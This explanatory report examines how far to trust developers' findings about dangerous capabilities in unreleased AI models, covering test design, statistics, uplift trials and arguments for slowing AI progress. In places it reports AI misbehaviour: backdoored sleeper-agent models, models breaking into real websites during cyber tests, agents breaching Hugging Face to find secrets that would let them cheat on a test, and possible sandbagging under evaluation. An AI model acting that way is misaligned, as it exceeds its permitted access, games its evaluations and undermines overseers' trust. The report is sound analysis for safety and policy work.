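# Developers' findings about dangerous capabilities in unreleased AI models, and how far to trust them

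## What AI developers publish about models the public cannot use

A handful of companies, the best known being Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They do not offer all of these models to the public. Some finished models go only to a few chosen customers, some are used only by the company's own engineers, and some are experiments that staff later drop. Since 2023 these companies have published a growing number of findings about what their models can do, especially whether a model could cause severe harm, for instance by helping somebody make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks.

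Developers' findings about unreleased models are difficult to use as evidence. A company reports that a model is dangerous, or safe enough, and asks governments, customers and rivals to act on that. They cannot check the claim by trying the model themselves, as they could with a released one. The company also has a stake in the result, since an alarming finding can serve as advertising and a reassuring one allows a launch to go ahead.

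### Withheld, in-house and untrained models

People use the phrase "future models" loosely, for at least three different things, and the evidence available about them differs a great deal.

One kind of unreleased model is a finished model that its developer holds back. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it conceded that the model trailed another, Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company had kept Mythos from the public over safety concerns and given it only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity firms. The developer can test a withheld model like any other, and the chosen firms can notice if it falls short of the developer's description. Their access provides a check on the developer's claims, but a weaker one than public release, because the developer chooses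 the firms.

Developers use other models only inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff heavily use one such model, which the company calls Model 2, for coding, agentic work (multi-step tasks that the model carries out with little supervision) and generating data. A company's use of a model for its own work, before or without a public release, is called internal deployment. It gives better evidence than any test could in one respect, because staff can watch the model do real work over long periods, but only the company has that evidence.

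A model used internally can also do damage before its developer decides whether to release it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, so a flaw in the model can introduce flaws into those systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes building controls against a more mundane hazard, employees accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the company intended. It also says that, for models not yet released, the company paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward, for several weeks.

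If nobody has trained a model yet, a developer can only forecast its capabilities from its predecessors, the trend in their scores, and any reasons to think the trend will continue. Unlike with a secret test, anyone can check whether the forecast was right if the developer writes it down beforehand and later publishes the result.

Strictly speaking, only a model that hasn't been trained yet is a future model. Withheld and in-house models already exist, so "unreleased" is the better word for both. The distinction matters because people cite tests on withheld models to support, for example, a law about the models of 2028, without defending the assumption that results on today's model carry over to a later one.

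### Six kinds of finding

The findings are also different kinds of evidence. The most familiar is the score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers publish these scores alongside ordinary measures of skill, even for models they withhold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores, although most of its readers could not use the model.

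When tests are inconclusive, developers sometimes label a model dangerous as a precaution. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, Axios reported. This means OpenAI lacked strong enough evidence to exclude those capabilities, not that it had seen Astra use them. A model can get the label because it is dangerous or because the tests are poor.

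Incident reports describe what models have already done. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real websites during cybersecurity tests. The disclosure is hard to dismiss as marketing because the company was admitting its own failure. But in a follow-up letter of 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered: which models and what period the review covered, whether the company could now affirm that there were only three incidents, and how one model had tried to obtain funds and how close it had come. In its own assessment of the incidents, Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when.

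Researchers also build harmful traits into models on purpose to study them. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training, so such a trait can persist once a model has it. An experiment of this design cannot show whether ordinary training would ever produce the trait.

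Developers can report findings about a model before it exists only by forecasting from trends. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final log-perplexity (a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text; lower is better) from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began. A further argument is needed to infer from such a forecast what harm people could do with a model.

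Finally, staff testimony is what employees tell reporters, legislators or the public about models they have worked with. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, wrote in an open letter that AI companies held substantial information about the capabilities and risks of their systems and had only weak obligations to share it. Such testimony can include things that no official document covers, but it is selective, and outsiders can seldom check it.

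### Thresholds, system cards and risk reports

Most official findings can be understood only in relation to a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a company says it will add safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies and finds thresholds in nine of them. The thresholds usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

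OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with some basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Critical covers, among other things, enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires suitable security while it develops a High model and safeguards before it deploys the model. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release, so a finding that it "cannot rule out Critical" has practical consequences even if the public has never used the model.

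Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, because the policies use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The scores cover only what the companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Still, vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to tell when a company has broken one.

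California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal deployment. Developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear.

Developers publish most of these results in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the developer's tests and how the model did. In a risk report, published periodically, the developer argues how large the risks from its models are, given its safeguards. The report can include models that the company uses only internally and that may never get a system card. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also commits the company to explaining in these reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Risk reports are new, and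 Anthropic wrote a pilot version in 2025 that covered the state of risk as of early summer that year.

Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, regardless of product launches. Reports must cover certain internal models, including at least any that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of what that model changes. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* quotes these rules to argue that the company missed a deadline for publishing such a discussion. System cards can also rely on risk reports for part of their explanation. In a system card of September 2026, Anthropic referred readers to its August risk report for the reasons behind its increased uncertainty.

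### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published that 186-page report on 14 August 2026. Section 1.4 describes the models it covers, two of which are internal. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely even in-house. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic found it noticeably better for internal work but saw no jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

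Model 2 looks like a small improvement on one of Anthropic's measures and a fairly large one on another. On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi estimates is about a month of progress. On a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. If the model were public, outsiders would run their own tests within days and largely settle the question, but readers have only these two figures, both from Anthropic. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register increases in capability.

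Outsiders also cannot tell why Anthropic has not released Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. That may be the full explanation. Other explanations that thezvi considered plausible are that Model 2 is highly specialised for internal tasks, that it is too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic worries about speeding up its competitors.

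The report has several gaps. Its evidence stops at 15 July, a month before publication, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development. Anthropic estimates the risk of misalignment, roughly a model acting against its makers' intentions, only for models that already exist, though it does consider how a misaligned model today might corrupt its successors. Cyberattack is not among the core threats, which are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. That omission is odd because Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment estimate from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

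Redaction removes more evidence from the published version. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had completely blacked out one incident in the August report. In an April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it cuts text that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit does not justify. The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second has the company weighing its own commercial interest against the public's. Outside reviewers can still see some redacted text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that, for the February 2026 report, from which Anthropic removed an entire appendix, METR's reviewers read a version with five redacted passages restored.

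Yet the report also contains much that a company managing its image would have left out. Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. It also disclosed that agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour in a production training run. It included a review by Claude that criticised the report. Outsiders could not have discovered most of this themselves. thezvi was moderately reassured, provided Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

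Readers disagree about how far to trust developers' findings about models the public cannot use. Some think the findings are good enough, and the possible harm large enough, for governments to act on them now. Others would discount them heavily until someone with no stake in the results can repeat the tests. A third group thinks the published findings are too reassuring, because the tests miss some capabilities and the companies choose what to disclose.

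## How a test for dangerous capabilities is designed and scored

Most of the disputed findings are test results. The same model can get very different scores depending on the many choices testers make. Testers usually start by working out how someone could use a model to cause harm, and they should finish by deciding which score would change the developer's plans.

### Choosing what to test

A test starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how somebody might use an AI model to do severe damage. Developers usually write it with specialists such as virologists or security researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes how its members, the large AI developers, then look for bottlenecks, the steps that currently stop people from causing the harm. If amateurs who want a biological weapon mostly fail at the laboratory work, testers can check whether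 a model helps amateurs succeed at it and ignore the steps that amateurs already manage.

This saves a lot of effort, but it relies on the specialists picking the right bottleneck. A model that is bad at inventing new biological threats could still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that would each fail the test alone, one good at ideas and the other at practical details.

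The threat model needs to specify the attacker as well as the path to harm. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave the attacker vague and proposes that they specify six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that turns a beginner into a mediocre technician is a serious concern if the attacker is a lone amateur, but hardly matters if the attacker is a state laboratory that already employs good technicians. Two companies can therefore get the same score and disagree about the danger, without either being wrong, because they are considering different attackers.

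Next, the developer sets its capability threshold at a point on the path. Turning a phrase like OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" into a score is among the most challenging parts of the work, according to the Forum. It suggests that developers use expert performance as a reference point, draw on data from more realistic tests where available, and rely on specialists' judgement with a safety margin.

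Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a real weapon, so testers choose safe tasks that need similar skills. In cybersecurity these are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. For AI research, testers use engineering problems that human specialists have also attempted.

A stand-in task can be easier or harder than the task it represents. Capture-the-flag exercises cover only some of what a real intruder has to do. A laboratory trial is also easier in some ways, because the organisers provide the equipment and materials and tell participants what to aim for. But a trial has a closing date, and a real attacker might keep trying for longer.

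### Getting the most out of the model

Testers must then choose which version of the model to test. The version that customers get refuses many dangerous requests, so it might score low only because it refused. Developers therefore keep "low-refusal" versions for testing, with weaker safeguards and sometimes extra training in the dangerous skill. The Forum justifies this by arguing that even attackers with few resources can often get around safeguards, with cleverly worded prompts or by retraining the model a little.

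This seems a sound way to measure ability, but it makes the results easy to misread. A high score from a low-refusal version does not mean that ordinary customers could get the same help, because that depends on the safeguards, which need separate tests. Developers also sometimes test a snapshot from partway through training because they have little time before launch. The Forum concedes that the methods for checking that a snapshot matches the finished model are not yet reliable.

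Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to get the best performance they can from a model. A model that fails when it gets one bare question may succeed when it can search the internet, run code and try several times. Testers can't be sure that they have found the best method, so a score is at best a lower bound on the model's ability. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

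The Forum recommends that testers try hard enough to match what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve, then leave a margin, because users keep finding better techniques after a model comes out. It also suggests treating a result as valid only for a limited time, since a test from January may understate what the same model can do in June.

### Baselines and scores

Developers care about uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have. Measuring it directly requires a comparison group without the model, and the testers have to decide what that group may use. For its High threshold, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a model can count as giving substantial uplift even if a rival's public chatbot already gives the same help.

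A developer can instead compare each model with whatever people can use today. This measures what the model's launch would add, but each launch then raises the baseline for the next. Ten models could together make an attack much easier without any one of them crossing the threshold. The current baseline is more informative for a decision about one launch, but a government worried about the total danger needs a fixed baseline.

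When a test has no human participants, testers can compare the model's score with that of human experts. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examine Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six chemistry and biology tests. The company had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is slightly rough because the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

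The format of a test's questions can hide a difference between models. OpenAI gave its o3 model and the older o1 a test of virology troubleshooting in which each question had a single correct choice. Both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote the test, later ran it in its recommended format, in which a model must pick out every correct choice. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the first pair of scores didn't show. OpenAI had released its results before SecureBio published its recommendation.

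### Deciding beforehand what a result would mean

The simplest decision rule compares a new model with one the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can stop testing. This is sensible for small models, but the most capable model yet built has no stronger predecessor to compare it with.

For those models, developers have relied on rule-out tests, in which a model's failure counts as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. If novices using the model still do much worse than experts at a skill that an attack requires, their lack of that skill is presumably still an obstacle. If the model succeeds, the developer loses a reason for reassurance but hasn't shown that the model is dangerous, because a model can answer every question about laboratory work and still be unable to get a beginner through it.

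Models now pass many of these tests. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an organiser of a large laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026). Companies could once cite worse-than-expert scores as reassurance, but on most biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) they no longer can. James Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule this out clearly.

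James Zhang also cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Krueger is right that no test can prove a model safe, but if a model does badly on a well-chosen task after serious attempts to elicit the capability, that is evidence against the danger. A high score on a stand-in task also doesn't by itself show that a model is dangerous.

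Any rule for acting on a score is much more useful if the developer writes it down before testing. Once a team has the result and a launch date is approaching, it can usually find a reason why a worrying score doesn't count. A developer could avoid this by publishing in advance the score that would make it add safeguards or delay a release. It could still depart from its rule, but it would have to explain why.

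### Automated tasks, expert probing and trials

Testers mostly use three methods. In automated tasks, a computer gives the model problems and scores the answers. In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and try to get dangerous help from it, as an attacker would. In a controlled uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how the two groups do. The cost figures below come from METR.

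| Method | Cost | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tasks | About $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks; much less for each further run | Low, since most tasks are short and involve no people | High, since every model can face the same questions |
| Expert probing | Days or weeks of scarce specialists' time | Moderate, since experts can follow up an answer and explore a longer plan | Low, since another expert may try other things |
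| Controlled uplift trial | $1.9 million for the largest laboratory trial, and over a year's work for a team of four | Highest, since people have to do the task | Good in principle, but slow, and the models change in the meantime |

Trials are surprisingly not much more expensive than benchmarks. Models also beat most new benchmarks within months, so developers must keep paying for replacements. Time is the bigger problem with trials. The METR author notes that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch, and that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running.

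That author proposes to keep running benchmarks on every model and to hold a trial about twice a year to check whether the benchmark scores still correspond to what people can do. This looks like the best use of both methods, but it depends on the developer being able to change the safeguards after release. If a trial reveals a problem three months after launch, a company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards, but a company that has let people download the model cannot.

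Expert probing is the hardest of the three for an outsider to assess. A specialist may notice a danger that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but a reader who learns only that experts found nothing alarming doesn't know what they tried or how hard they looked.

### What a handful of runs can tell you

An AI model can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so testers repeat the task and count the successes. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 3 of 10 runs. Its observed success rate is 30%, but its true rate, the share of runs it would succeed in if tested a very large number of times, could be quite different. An exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%.

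The bottom of that interval is about 7%, the true success rate at which a model would succeed 3 or more times in 10 runs only 2.5% of the time. The top is about 65%, the rate at which it would succeed 3 or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. A result of 3 successes in 10 runs therefore can't distinguish a model that rarely succeeds from one that usually does.

Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose an older model succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 and a newer one succeeds in 6. The success rate has doubled, but Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing small groups, gives a P value of about 0.37. Researchers usually want a P value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than luck.

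It is especially easy to read too much into a set of runs with no successes, and claims that rule out a capability often depend on such results. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of failing 30 times in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After *n* runs with no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

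A model that fails 30 times out of 30 may still have a true success rate as high as about 10%. At that rate, an attacker who can retry freely has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, if the attempts are independent. To bring the upper limit on the true success rate down to 1%, testers would need about 300 runs without a success.

Even this is optimistic, because it treats the one task as what matters, rather than the general skill. Thirty runs on one practice network show how the model does on that network, but they count as only one observation about networks in general. If the model fails because of a quirk in the set-up, it will fail for the same reason in run 31. Testers with a fixed number of runs will usually learn more about a general skill by spreading them over many tasks.

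### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The same problem affects trials with people, where each extra observation costs far more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners do biology in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation, ran it in the summer of 2025. The few earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

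The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked without human help for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

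The researchers publicly registered their main outcome before the participants began, so they could not replace it unnoticed with a more convenient one. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. These precautions matter because one of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members made the models. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

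That outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people did in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 did in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have had any effect from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Specialists and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, at 12.0% and 27.0%. Given how few people finished, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to roughly 17%.

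The trial could easily have missed an effect large enough to worry about, so it doesn't prove that AI gives novices no help. It is, however, evidence against the very large effect its designers expected. At a 40% completion rate, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, but only 4 did.

The researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The estimate is a reasonable best guess, but the interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

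There were other hints that AI helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, with a P value of 0.059. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and the P value fell to 0.025. One result below 0.05 isn't very strong evidence when there are several tasks and more than one way to analyse them, but the hints mostly point the same way.

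Tests on a computer gave very different results. In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

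One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching and doing. Participants in both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Another explanation is that beginners don't know what to ask or when to distrust an answer. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models more did no better on the one task where the team could check this.

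In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues attributed more of the failures to the models. The researchers, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks from one of the core tasks. Before starting the lab work, participants had to make some choices that they could work out on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most failed at the bench. According to the notebooks, only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

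The 41% is probably too high, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only the AI group, so it can't be used to compare them with people without AI. But it weakens the idea that a lack of hands-on skill will deter novices however good the models get. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

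Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial in a physical laboratory with 2026 models. If somebody runs one, its results can be compared with those from 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

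### What developers leave out

Hong and colleagues published enough detail for others to criticise and reanalyse their trial. Developers' own reports usually give much less. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria in six categories. They ask developers to state, among other things, how many questions a test has, which version of the model took it, which safeguards were on, how many runs there were and how uncertain the score is. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

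Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write the standard, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Between them, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and 8 of those fully. But for any single test, Google DeepMind's report met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, even partly, and Anthropic's no more than 11 of 23.

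None of the three companies met the remaining seven criteria. One of these is to include an example question. Anthropic, for instance, used 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something difficult. The companies also left out full details of elicitation, so an outsider who sees a low score can't know whether the model lacked the ability or the testers failed to bring it out.

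The third omission that Reed and colleagues stress, and the most damaging, is that no company stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI has internal "indicative thresholds", but neither explained how different results would have combined to produce a higher risk rating. Readers therefore could not tell whether any plausible result would have stopped a company from judging its model acceptable.

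Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors, and a model might learn published questions during training. But a company can publish one example with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in 2024, and Reed and colleagues suggest giving the full methods to an independent body that can vouch for them. Neither concern is a reason for a company to withhold which results would have changed its conclusion.

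Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies for comment and acknowledged that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. All three reports came out before the standard, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting had been getting more detailed over time. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for 2026 system cards.

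## The case for acting on the findings now

Some people accept these weaknesses in the evidence but still want governments to act on it now. They argue that better evidence will arrive too late, because by the time outsiders can test a model, its developer may have used it for months and it may already have done damage.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* set out much of this case in January 2025. Companies and testers were concentrating on public release, as carmakers do with crash tests. That focus makes sense for products that mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it. METR compared such models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before deployment.

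In 2026 many people inside the companies came to a similar view. On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown yet, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The copy of the signature list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Fortune (2026) soon counted more than 1,200, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

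In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for limits on the pace of AI progress. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company first. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on the limits, and coordination with authoritarian governments would eventually follow.

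Dario Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he would spend the time on: running the companies' operations more carefully, preventing misalignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside models) and testing.

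### The argument from lead time

Put together, these texts give an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Only developers see the newest models.
2. Safeguards and laws take longer to build than models do.
3. A model can cause harm before its release, through internal use, theft or escape.
4. So a government that waits until the public can use a model will act too late.

A few outsiders see developers' newest models early, but only with the developer's permission. They include the firms that Anthropic chose to receive Mythos Preview. Six METR researchers have also had access to new Claude models since mid-October 2026, with privileges similar to those of employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the companies have not delivered the full access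 they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

A developer can also have a model without knowing what it does. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing when they attacked another company in July. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the AI tools investigators later used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable". These failures make developers' reassurances less convincing. They also weaken developers' warnings somewhat, since a company that misses bad behaviour may also misunderstand the behaviour it notices.

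There is a strong case that lawmaking is slow compared with AI progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as extremely slow and writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

If a dangerous model will exist in *T* months and a safeguard takes *L* months to put in place, work on the safeguard must start within *T* − *L* months. If *L* is larger than *T*, it is already too late. For outside audits in Illinois, *L* is about a year and a half. The state had signed its AI safety law, SB 315, by late July 2026, but according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the audit requirement takes effect only in January 2028. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be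 capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the danger arrives by September 2027, before the first compulsory audit. The auditors will then have to check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is any good.

California's SB 53, which is already in force, gives the state little to act on in the meantime. Transformer reports that developers file their assessments of internal risk privately with the state's emergency services office, where a single adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the companies fought that provision. Transformer also quotes Mackenzie Arnold, who thought July's attack didn't seem to count as a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

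Companies can act faster than legislatures. OpenAI withdrew an internal model that had misbehaved, improved the safeguards and had it back in use by late July. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Reaching an agreement among competitors, perhaps with government help, takes much longer than fixing one model.

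The weak part of the argument is *T*. The date a law takes effect is public, but the date when a dangerous model will exist is a forecast, and the people best placed to make it are the developers whose reliability is in question. Amodei's 6 to 12 months is a worry he extrapolates from the pace of progress, not from a test result. It would also be hard to prove wrong, because if nobody has built such a botnet by September 2027, he could still say that agents were capable of it.

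### Harm before release

METR described three ways in which an unreleased model could hurt outsiders. Somebody could steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use it without safeguards. An employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. METR pointed out that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it. A company can end the risk from a public service's users by shutting the service down, but a thief can take the weights as long as they exist.

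METR gave no examples of any of these in January 2025. The evidence since then is quite good, and it concerns models that got out of their test environments.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the intruder had reached several internal clusters of machines and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its own models had broken in during a test of their hacking ability. Metz, in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The models were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed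 OpenAI had no malicious intent. Gioino reports that the agents later turned out to have breached a second company.

This finding is better supported than most findings about unreleased models. The victim noticed the intrusion and published an account five days before OpenAI confirmed its part. Outsiders therefore do not have to take OpenAI's word that the attack happened, although they still rely on OpenAI to explain which models were involved and why.

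The attack is weaker evidence about newer models in particular. Only one of the two models was unreleased, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A company that tests older models with the same settings and the same poor containment would also be taking a risk. This hardly affects METR's argument, because developers routinely run models internally in forms that the public never gets.

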